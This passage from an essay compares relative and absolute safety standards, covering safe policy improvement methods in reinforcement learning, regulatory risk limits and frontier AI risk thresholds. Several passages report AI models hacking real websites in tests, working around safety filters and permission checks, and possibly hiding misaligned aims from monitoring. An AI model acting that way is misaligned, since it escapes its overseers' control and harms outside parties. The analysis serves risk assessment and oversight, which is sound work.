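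The simplest approach is to estimate from the records how the world responds to each action, then compute the best policy for that estimated model. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) tested this on a 25-square grid where moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. The baseline had a return of 0.4, and the best possible policy 0.6. Over 100,000 repetitions, the approach improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, even from large sets of records. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the records contained only one or two examples of them, and one lucky outcome was enough to make a bad action look excellent.

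### Testing a candidate before accepting it

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a program that splits the recorded data in two. It uses the first part to pick a promising candidate policy and the second to test it, by computing a lower bound that the candidate's true return exceeds with probability 1 − δ. If the bound reaches a threshold chosen by the user, the program returns the candidate. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution, and the baseline stays in use.

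The calculation is the same whether the user sets the threshold at the baseline's return, which is a relative standard, or takes it from a regulation, which is an absolute one.

The hard part is estimating the return of a policy that nobody has run. Importance sampling does this by giving more weight to recorded histories that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. Suppose that at each step the new policy always takes an action that the baseline takes half the time. Over ten steps, only one recorded history in 1,024 matches the new policy, and it gets a weight of 1,024. Over 20 steps, about one in a million matches, so the estimate depends entirely on a handful of histories.

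The test needs no model of the environment and works even with infinitely many states, but its lower bounds are hard to get right. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) describes three ways to compute them. One tends to be too cautious, another tends to be too optimistic, and the third assumes a normal distribution, which is wrong when there are few histories.

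### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues call their method safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB. From the records, the program counts how often each action occurs in each state and estimates a model. It marks every state-action pair with fewer than N records as uncertain, and the new policy must give those pairs the same probability as the baseline does. In each state, the program gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least N records. It then recalculates the values under the new policy and repeats the process until nothing changes.

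Suppose that in some state the doctors give drug A with probability 0.5, drug B with 0.3 and drug C with 0.2. The records hold hundreds of cases of A and B but only three of C, and B looks better than A. The new policy gives B with probability 0.8 and never gives A. It still gives C with probability 0.2, whether the three patients on C recovered or died.

Laroche and colleagues prove that the result is a safe policy improvement with probability at least 1 − δ and margin

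ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)) − [ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂)]

The first term covers errors in the estimated model M̂. V_max is the largest possible return, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter, which is 20 for a discount factor γ of 0.95. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and the factor 2^|S| allows for an action leading to any state. The term in square brackets is the improvement that the estimated model predicts, which offsets some of the possible error. A larger N reduces the first term but leaves fewer places where the policy can change, so the predicted improvement also shrinks.

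For the grid of 25 squares, with N = 20 and δ = 0.1, the first term is about 126. No return on that grid can exceed 1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at these settings. The evidence for SPIBB at practical settings comes from experiments. With N = 20, even its worst 1 per cent of runs were, on average, no worse than the baseline, and with large data sets it came close to the best possible policy.

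A variant can lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but not raise it, so it could drop drug C if the three patients did badly. Laroche and colleagues have no guarantee for this variant, but it was safer in their experiments and earned more reward in most of them.

The task is harder when the baseline is better. On randomly generated problems, Laroche and colleagues varied the baseline's return between that of random behaviour and the best possible. When the baseline was a tenth of the way up, the simple approach was already safe and beat SPIBB on small data sets, but when it was nine-tenths of the way up, only the SPIBB methods remained safe in their worst runs. A method can therefore count as "safe" by beating a policy that is little better than random.

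Doctors seldom follow a written rule that a program could copy, so Simão and colleagues estimate the baseline from how often each action occurs in the records. They prove that the guarantee still holds with a larger margin, and that the extra margin shrinks as more histories are recorded. In *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) avoid copying doctors. Their program recommends an action only if there are enough records of it and it looks at least as good as current practice, and otherwise defers to the doctor. This gives clinicians a short list of proposed changes to review.

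### How much data the guarantee needs

The original SPIBB formula guarantees a margin of 0.1 with 90 per cent confidence only if the data contain about 100 million records of each state-action pair that the program may change. That figure is for a problem with 100 states, four actions, returns of at most 1 and a discount factor (γ) of 0.95. With 1,000 states, it rises to about 900 million.

In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) reduced this by changing the proof but not the algorithm. They treat an action with many possible outcomes as a chain of yes-or-no steps: whether it leads to the first state, if not, whether to the second, and so on. Each step has only two outcomes, so the factor 2^|S| disappears. The figures fall to about 21 million records for 100 states and 27 million for 1,000. A further refinement lowers them again, but 100 states still require more than 10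 million records per pair. Wienhöft and colleagues call this infeasible in practice and, like most researchers in the field, then treat N as a setting to tune. With their smaller values of N, the program began to improve on the baseline in the grid world with about half as much data.

Knowledge of how the environment works can reduce the data needed for a guarantee. If a robot slips with the same unknown probability on every square of an icy floor, a slip anywhere is evidence about every square. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool records in this way and discard actions that cannot be part of an optimal policy. In their tests, this cut the data needed for the same guarantee by several orders of magnitude. The saving depends on the assumption that the probabilities are the same.

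Proofs in this area can also be wrong. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) introduced a version of SPIBB that allows small changes to the baseline policy even where data are scarce, and presented it as provably safe. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that the proof relies on the false assumption that uncertainty cannot grow too much from one step to the next. Its counterexample is an action that is equally likely to lead to any of n states. Each of those states has on average an nth of the records, so the uncertainty about it is at least √n times as large. If the discount factor γ is above about 0.71, two such states are enough to break the assumption.

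Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by also requiring the new policy to be at least as good as the baseline in every state, as estimated from the recorded returns. Yet another of their versions, which has no guarantee, performed best in the whole SPIBB family. For their performance tests they chose the settings that earned the most reward, which for the soft methods meant δ = 1, or zero confidence. They found that the bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data. The proofs show why copying the baseline is a sensible design, but they do not certify the resulting policy for most realistic data sets.

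### Keeping most of the baseline's reward while learning

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies a company that repeatedly chooses among a few options and sees the reward of the one it picked. The company can experiment, but at every round its total reward so far must be at least (1 − α) times what the baseline option would have earned by then, where α is the largest fraction of the baseline's reward it may lose.

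Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 a round, other options earn between 0 and 1, and α is 0.1. The floor is then 0.45 a round. The company has to begin with the baseline, because a first experiment that earned nothing would put it below the floor. After 100 rounds of the baseline it has 50 against a floor of 45, so it can run 11 experiments in a row and stay above the floor even if all of them earn nothing. At each round, the algorithm tries a promising option only if the total would stay above the floor in the worst plausible case, and otherwise plays the baseline. Wu and colleagues proved that the extra reward lost to this caution is roughly proportional to 1/α and barely grows with time.

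Unlike the guarantee in safe policy improvement, this one holds throughout the learning period. But it applies to running totals, so gains in a good month can offset losses in a bad week. This suits revenue better than injuries, because better results at other times don't help a patient who was harmed in the bad week.

### A fixed limit on expected cost

All these methods put everything that matters into one reward. A constrained Markov decision process gives harm a separate measure, called cost, and a limit of its own. The task is to

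maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected total reward, J_c is the expected total cost and d is a number fixed in advance. If each harmful event costs 1, then J_c is the expected number of harmful events in a run, leaving discounting aside. This is an absolute standard, but for an average: with d = 0.1, a policy that causes ten harms in one run out of 100 and none in the others still complies.

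Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) gave a widely used method for this problem in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. At each update, the program considers only policies close to the current one, because its estimates come from the current policy's experience. From those whose estimated cost is at most d, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward. They prove that the true cost can exceed d by at most √(2κ) · γε / (1 − γ)², where κ is the size of the permitted step and ε measures how much the new policy's choices can raise the cost in any one state. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the excess could be as much as 54ε. The program also learns by acting, so it may cause harm during training unless it trains in a simulator.

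*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci, 2022) starts from formal requirements for the system and checks each policy change with high-confidence evaluation, as Thomas and colleagues do.

### Seventy-five trials or three hundred

Suppose a hospital's current dosing rule harms 4 per cent of patients, a figure the hospital knows precisely from long experience. A new rule has harmed nobody so far. The hospital could require the new rule to be no worse than the old one, or it could require any rule it uses to harm at most 1 per cent of patients.

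If the new rule's true rate of harm is p, the chance of n trials in a row without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the bound is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95 per cent confidence, about 75 harmless trials show that the new rule's rate of harm is below 4 per cent, and about 300 show that it is no more than 1 per cent.

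| Trials without harm | No worse than the old rule | At most 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 75 | Keep the old rule | Allow neither |
| 75 to 299 | Adopt the new rule | Allow neither |
| 300 or more | Adopt the new rule | Adopt the new rule |

If one patient comes to harm, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the two requirements rise to roughly 120 and 475 trials. Even a rule that truly harms only 0.5 per cent of patients, half the limit, can easily fail. It has a 69 per cent chance of getting through 75 trials without harm, but only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300.

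The relative problem always has a solution, because the baseline is no worse than itself. Simão and colleagues note that SPIBB at its strictest setting reproduces the baseline. The constrained problem may have no solution, either because no policy meets the limit or because nobody can yet show that one does. Before 300 trials, the hospital may have a rule that meets the limit but no proof that it does. The limit also makes that proof harder to get, because the trials must either be exempt from it or take place in another setting.

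### When no policy meets the limit

A hospital that allows neither rule and stops giving the drug has in effect chosen a third policy, which may harm more than 4 per cent of patients. So a fixed limit needs a fallback for when no policy passes, and that fallback has its own risk. The relative standard already has a fallback, the existing policy, but nobody has checked that it is acceptable.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, criticize SPIBB for assuming that the baseline is safe and for putting no limit on the actual danger of the policy it returns. They add a shield that removes any action whose danger exceeds a fixed threshold θ.

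The user supplies a list of unsafe states, a list of target states and a map of which moves are possible. The program uses the records to estimate a range for the probability of each move. For each action, it then calculates the worst-case chance, within those ranges, of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target, assuming the safest choices afterwards. If that chance exceeds the threshold θ, the program forbids the action, even if the baseline uses it often. SPIBB then improves the policy using the remaining actions. With high probability, all the remaining actions meet the threshold in the real environment. The threshold applies separately in each state and does not count risks already taken, so the chance of entering an unsafe state over a whole run can be greater than θ.

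Galesloot and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times on four test problems. In the largest, a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the average of the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, shielded agents with little data avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

The proof requires every state to have at least one action that meets the threshold. If a state has none, no shield exists, and the program instead allows the action that comes closest, along with any others nearly as good. *Constrained Policy Optimization* has a similar fallback, in which the next update only reduces cost if no nearby policy meets the limit. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, train for higher return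 where the constraint seems achievable and for fewer violations where it does not. These fallbacks are reasonable, but once one is in use, meeting d or θ is no longer guaranteed.

### Higher reward with more harm

A relative guarantee covers only the quantity being compared. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots earns one point per parcel and loses five per collision. The baseline policy delivers 100 parcels a day with four collisions, for a score of 80. A new policy delivers 125 with eight collisions, scoring 85. The new policy passes a safe policy improvement test that allows no drop in score, even though it doubles the number of collisions.

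A heavier penalty for collisions would help only if somebody knew the right weight. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) instead requires the new policy to be no worse than the baseline on each objective separately. The baseline itself meets this requirement, so the problem always has a solution. The user still chooses weights, but only to rank the permitted policies. If the weights are badly wrong, the program may improve the wrong objective, but with probability at least 1 − δ no objective falls below the baseline by more than a stated margin. Satija and colleagues tested the method on a grid world and on intensive-care records of treatment for sepsis.

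The same calculation can give an absolute guarantee. The program adds the predicted improvement to the baseline's measured performance and subtracts the possible error. With high probability, the new policy meets any fixed requirement below the result. If the requirement is higher, the program returns no solution. Satija and colleagues present this as an extension because constrained decision processes require the user to know the right limits beforehand.

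Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also bound both quantities, and their method works in environments too large for a table of states. They measure cost so that the fixed limit lies at zero. In the ideal case, with exact knowledge of how the data were distributed, they prove that the new policy π earns at least as much reward as the policy μ that produced the data, and that

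max(J_c(π), 0) ≤ max(J_c(μ), 0) + 1/λ

where λ is the weight on extra cost. The maximum with zero is each policy's excess over the limit. If the old policy kept within the limit, the new one exceeds it by at most 1/λ, which a large λ makes very small. If the old policy was over the limit, the new one may be over it by just as much and a little more.

The method did better in practice than this bound guarantees. On four simulated control tasks with a cost limit of 1, it was the only one of seven methods to stay within the limit every time. Its average cost was 0.51, compared with 1.20 for plain imitation of the data, and its average reward was almost the same (0.41 compared with 0.42). On one task, imitation had a cost of 1.75 and the new policy had a cost of 0.67. These results cover only four simulations, so for any other task a regulator would have only the theorem, which depends on the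 old policy.

### Staying close to a reference policy

One safeguard against a program that exploits faults in its reward is to limit how far it may depart from a trusted reference policy.

Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed a simple version. The quantilizer ranks the actions that the reference policy might take by their estimated value, keeps the best fraction q, and picks among them at random in proportion to the reference policy's own probabilities. With q = 0.1, it chooses from the top tenth. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any kind of harm, including kinds that nobody thought to measure,

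expected harm ≤ (1/q) × the reference policy's expected harm

If the reference policy never poisons anyone, neither does the quantilizer, no matter how highly the faulty reward function scores poisoning. But if the reference policy harms 4 per cent of people, the bound for q = 0.1 is 40 per cent, and the quantilizer reaches it if every harmful action is in the top tenth by reward. For q = 0.01 the bound is above 100 per cent, so it rules nothing out. Repeated choices also weaken the bound. A program that picks from the higher-scoring half at each of ten steps can make a harmful sequence up to 1,024 times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

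Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies*, treat the case where the reward is a proxy that correlates with the true reward as long as the program behaves like the reference policy. Let r be that correlation, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

where each gain is relative to the reference policy, and χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. Take r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, and the new policy may be worse than the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise χ² during training. In tests that included traffic control and insulin dosing, this worked better than the usual penalty, which compares only the probabilities of actions.

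This guarantee also depends on the reference policy's performance. If the reference policy causes harm with probability h, the inequality behind the result limits the new policy's probability of harm to h + √(h(1 − h)χ²). With χ² = 1, a reference policy that harms 4 per cent of people gives a limit of about 24 per cent. The limit falls to about 1 per cent only if the reference policy harms no more than one person in 10,000.

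A designer who knows h can use a quantilizer to meet an absolute standard. To keep harm below a limit T, q must be at least h/T. If the limit is 1 per cent and the reference policy causes harm in 0.2 per cent of trials, q can be as low as 0.2, so the quantilizer may choose from the best fifth of actions. If the reference policy causes harm in 4 per cent of trials, q would have to be 4, which is impossible because q cannot exceed 1. The designer must also establish h. By the rule of three, it takes about 1,500 harmless trials of the reference policy to show that it causes harm in no more than 0.2 per cent of trials.

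## Fixed limits on risk: where the numbers come from and how they could be checked

Someone has to choose the value of d or T before a program can be required to keep harm below it. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and railways have set such limits for decades, and most started from records of existing death rates.

### Aircraft, reactors and trains

The European guidance AMC 25.1309 gives the derivation of aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that prevent a safe landing. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, and faults in the aircraft's own systems accounted for about a tenth of them. The engineers who wrote the rule wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 possible faults that could destroy it, and gave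 each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The limit is therefore a "no worse than the old fleet" rule that regulators turned into a number and then kept unchanged. It applies to each fault separately, so an aircraft with 1,000 such faults could meet it and still crash ten times as often as the engineers intended.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986. For an average person living near a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the existing risk of accidental death, and the plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of dying of cancer. The commission put the risk of accidental death at about 5 in 10,000 a year, which makes the limit 5 in 10 million. Accidental deaths have since become more common, largely because of drug overdoses, most of which official statistics count as accidents. If regulators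 recalculated the limit every year, they would now allow reactors to pose more risk because more people die of overdoses.

The European railway standard EN 50126 describes three principles, one each from France, Germany and Britain.

The French principle is GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". A new railway system must pose no more total risk than a comparable existing one. This is a relative standard with a margin of zero. Because it compares total risk, a designer can accept more falls from platforms in return for fewer collisions.

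The German principle, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), starts from the death rate of children aged 5 to 15, the lowest of any age group, which the standard puts at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new system may raise that rate by at most 5 per cent, or one death per 100,000 people a year. The 5 per cent limit assumes that a person is exposed to about 20 technical systems at once. Children's death rates have since fallen in rich countries, but the limit has stayed the same.

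Britain requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and divides them into three zones. Intolerable risks are forbidden in all but exceptional circumstances, and negligible risks need no further reduction. In the tolerable zone between them, the operator must take every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) set the upper limit of the tolerable zone at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and the lower limit at 1 in a million. The upper limit for workers was roughly the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs, so it too began as a baseline.

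Suppose 1,000 people each face a 1 in 20,000 risk of death a year, which is in the tolerable zone. A barrier that halves the risk would prevent 0.025 deaths a year. If the analyst values a prevented death at £2 million, the barrier is worth £50,000 a year. The operator must install it if it costs £60,000 a year, but not if it costs £5 million a year. ALARP requires more barriers as they get cheaper, whereas MEM's limit doesn't change.

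These limits do not transfer easily to AI, because most of them concern the risk to one person. A risk of 5 in 10 million a year across 340 million Americans amounts to 170 expected deaths a year. A technology that killed 170 people every year in separate accidents would meet the limit, and so would one with a 1 in 2 million chance each year of killing everybody. Many people would regard the second technology as far worse. The railway standard partly allows for this by tightening MEM for systems that could kill more than about 100 people at once.

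### Proposals for frontier AI

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued for limits of this kind in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A company that writes down how much risk it will accept before seeing the test results cannot so easily decide afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable. It can also spend its safety budget where the risk is furthest over the limit. A limit on risk leaves the choice of safeguards open, so it does not lock in measures that later turn out to be poor.

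Koessler and colleagues would not rely on fixed risk limits alone, mainly because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. Companies also have an incentive to produce a low estimate if a high one would block a model's release. Whoever sets the limit has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make those choices.

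"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends using a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds, which are easier to test. US nuclear regulators also use risk limits indirectly, to determine which safety measures are adequate.

Suppose a regulator limits the chance of a successful biological attack with a model's help to 1 in 1,000 a year. Experts think that five groups a year would try, and that safeguards would stop nine attempts in ten from getting any help. If a group that gets help succeeds with probability p, then

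yearly risk ≈ 5 × 0.1 × p = 0.5p

The risk stays within the limit as long as p is at most 0.2 per cent. The developer can then look for the level of ability at which a model would raise p above 0.2 per cent, and set the capability threshold there. With safeguards that stop 99 attempts in 100, p could be as high as 2 per cent. But if 50 groups try instead of five, the true risk is ten times the estimate, and no test of the model would reveal the mistake.

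This is a reasonable compromise. The risk number may be badly wrong, but without one nobody can explain why a capability threshold is where it is. However, the number sometimes limits marginal risk rather than setting an absolute standard. In one of Koessler and colleagues' examples, the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage must not *increase* by more than a certain number of percentage points. Applying that limit requires an estimate of cybercrime without the model.

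Many of the numbers now in laws and company policies specify how severe a harm must be but leave its probability to judgement. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

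In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a highly advanced system. He called this probability the "Compton constant" after Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the atomic bomb project. According to the writer Pearl Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of the bomb destroying the earth had been calculated at more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, later maintained that there had never been any such chance.

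### The limits developers use

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in other industries. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, was one of the few with numerical conditions for deployment. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

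Both are absolute limits on test results, but their connection to risk is weak. If a model answers 1 restricted question in 20 and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of an earlier version with the same limits, calls them "near-meaningless". It also points out that xAI dismissed concerns about Grok Code Fast 1's MASK results because people were expected to use the model mainly for coding, although the framework had no exception for coding models.

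xAI has since dropped the numbers, as a company can do with any limit it sets for itself. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect from 30 June, commits the company to releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable with a margin of safety, but gives no figure for the acceptable risk or the margin.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states its conclusions in words. The table compares the company's February *Risk Report* (2026) with its 1 September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

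| Source of catastrophic risk | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or other misaligned behaviour by AI | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Model does not cross the capability threshold |

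The system card announces and explains the change in the first row. It does not present the next two as changes, and says that Anthropic "continues" to rate automated research as low. Without numbers, a reader can't tell whether the company revised these estimates or only its wording.

Anthropic uses numerical thresholds in its capability tests. On two long virology tasks, it treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a test of practical virology questions, the threshold is the human expert average of 0.221, another baseline turned into a fixed number, and the model scored 0.58. Results like these led Anthropic to apply stronger safeguards against biological misuse, as it had for earlier models, but it did not quantify its judgement that the remaining risk is low.

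### From "very low" to "low"

In April, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from its model Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The Risk Report of August 2026 raised the rating to "low". According to the September system card, the reason was greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 test runs, and that in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

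The August report said its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less sure of those arguments. That is a sensible way to treat uncertainty, and a company with a strict numerical limit would need a similar rule.

The change of rating did not cross any limit. In February, Anthropic had summed up all four risks as "low" and concluded that continuing to develop and release models passed a cost-benefit test for society, so it already considered "low" acceptable. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company would keep one of its stronger models internal but was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two and a half weeks later.

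Outsiders can check whether the evidence supports a rating given in words, even if they cannot check a number. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. That section covers the risk that AI could speed up research enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or that AI systems with dangerous goals could do the research. Anthropic rated the risk as very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model.

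METR found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also had a gap, since AI could speed up research a great deal before it automated all of it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating.

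METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that the model could not do such research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field. Anthropic planned to revise the section, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered the expected changes. The episode is a good argument for outside review, because a correct rating with poor support gives no assurance that the next one will be correct.

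### Checking a limit against a record

When a harm is common enough, the simplest check is to run the system and count. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves this way. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, cars that killed nobody would need

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

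to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' actual death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A software update partway through could make the earlier miles irrelevant.

Less serious events happen more often, so their rates can be measured sooner. Under 2 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that self-driving cars crash no more often than human drivers. Drawing a conclusion about deaths from this requires assuming that self-driving cars' crashes are no more deadly than those of human drivers. AI developers can also count less serious incidents. The September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, in fewer than 0.01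 per cent of monitored outputs. Developers can track that rate from one model to the next, but nobody knows how many such incidents there would be for every catastrophe.

No such test could verify aviation's limit of one in a billion. Even 1,000 aircraft flying without a break would need more than 340 years to complete three billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of individual parts. If each of three hydraulic systems fails once in 1,000 hours and the failures are independent, all three fail in the same hour once in a billion hours. But if a single event disables all three once in ten million hours, the true rate is about 100 times higher. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa, and the damage disabled all three hydraulic systems, causing a crash that killed 112 people.

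The same problem affects layers of AI safeguards. If training, an input filter and an output filter each stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests, one in a million gets through if their failures are independent. But a disguised request that gets past one safeguard may well get past the others.

### When the evidence is an argument

An engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control has no accident record from which to estimate a rate. Any claim that the risk lies below a limit then depends on an argument, which may itself be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote this out as

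P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) · P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) · P(flawed)

where "sound" and "flawed" refer to the argument. Suppose a careful argument puts the risk at one in a billion, there is one chance in 1,000 that it contains a serious mistake, and the risk would be one in 1,000 if it did. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the argument's own figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so a more precise calculation inside the argument would make no difference.

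American physicists made such a mistake in 1954. They expected a bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about six megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react.

Anthropic's August report tries to make its argument about misalignment explicit enough to examine. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explanation of that part of the report, notes that its treatment of the other risks is less formal. The report divides misalignment into the kinds Anthropic knows about, unknown kinds that would appear in a wide range of situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones. For each, the risk is

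probability × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm that nobody prevents

and the total is the sum of the three. Mowshowitz accepts this as bookkeeping but doubts that anyone can measure the terms.

A more serious difficulty is that the terms depend on one another. Much of Anthropic's case relies on the claim that its models have little ability to pursue hidden aims without leaving traces, and Anthropic acknowledges in its report that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Suppose an unknown kind of misalignment has a probability of 1 per cent and monitoring would prevent 90 per cent of the harm, so that the expected damage is 0.1 per cent of the full harm. If models are better at hiding than Anthropic believes, the probability might be 10 per cent and monitoring might prevent only 10 per cent of the harm. The expected damage would then be 9 per cent, or 90 times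 as much. Mowshowitz raises a similar objection to the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit harm from widespread unknown misalignment, arguing that people are unlikely to have dealt with a problem they haven't detected.

The last factor also depends on whether safeguards are switched on. The Next Web reported another disclosure from August, that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off. A calculation that assumed working filters would have been wrong for all of those exchanges, even if the filters had performed well in tests.

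### Is relative risk easier to measure?

People who favour relative standards often say that the difference in risk between two systems is easier to measure than the total risk of one. This is true when both systems face the same test cases and tend to make the same errors.

Suppose an old and a new filter each screen the same 10,000 requests. Both get the same 500 difficult ones wrong. The old filter alone gets another 40 wrong, and the new one alone gets another 20 wrong, for totals of 540 and 520. If researchers had tested the filters on separate samples, this gap of 20 would be weak evidence, because chance alone would typically move it by about 32. Because the filters screened the same requests, the 500 shared errors cancel out and chance typically moves the gap by only about eight. The gap is therefore good evidence that the new filter is better.

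Unknown factors can also cancel out when two models are compared. In the example of the biological attack, nobody knew whether five or 50 groups would try. If two models would attract the same groups and have equally good safeguards, the one that gives less help is less risky whichever number is right. Checking a model against an absolute limit would require knowing the number. This cancellation is the best argument for relative measurement, but it fails if the new model is cheaper or easier to obtain and so attracts more groups.

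The advantage is reversed when both rates are rare and someone has to estimate each from separate data. Let p₁ be the new system's rate of harm, p₂ the old system's, c a constant, and z the number of standard errors required, 1.96 for the usual 95 per cent interval. Roughly, the number of trials needed is

against a constant: n ≈ z²p₁ / (c − p₁)²

against another estimate: n ≈ z²(p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)² for each system

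If c equals p₂ and the two rates are close, comparing the systems needs about twice as many trials of the new system as a test against c, plus an equal number of trials of the old one. The benefits office needed a little over 50,000 cases to show that its AI had a lower error rate than its staff when it already knew the staff's rate. If it also has to measure the staff's rate, it needs about 115,000 cases each from the AI and the staff, or 230,000 in all.

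The same is true of deaths on the road. Kalra and Paddock could treat the human death rate as a constant because Americans drive about three trillion miles a year. Suppose nobody had kept records, and researchers had to follow people and self-driving cars for equal numbers of miles. If the cars kill nobody, the researchers need at least five deaths on the human side to conclude that the cars are safer, because two equally dangerous groups would split five deaths that way only 3 per cent of the time. At the usual rate, people drive about 460 million miles for every five deaths. The two groups together would drive about 920 million miles, more than three times the 275 million needed to check the cars against a constant.

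A strict enough limit can still require more testing than a comparison. If a regulator set the limit at a tenth of the human death rate, the cars would need to drive 2.75 billion miles without a death to show that they met it.

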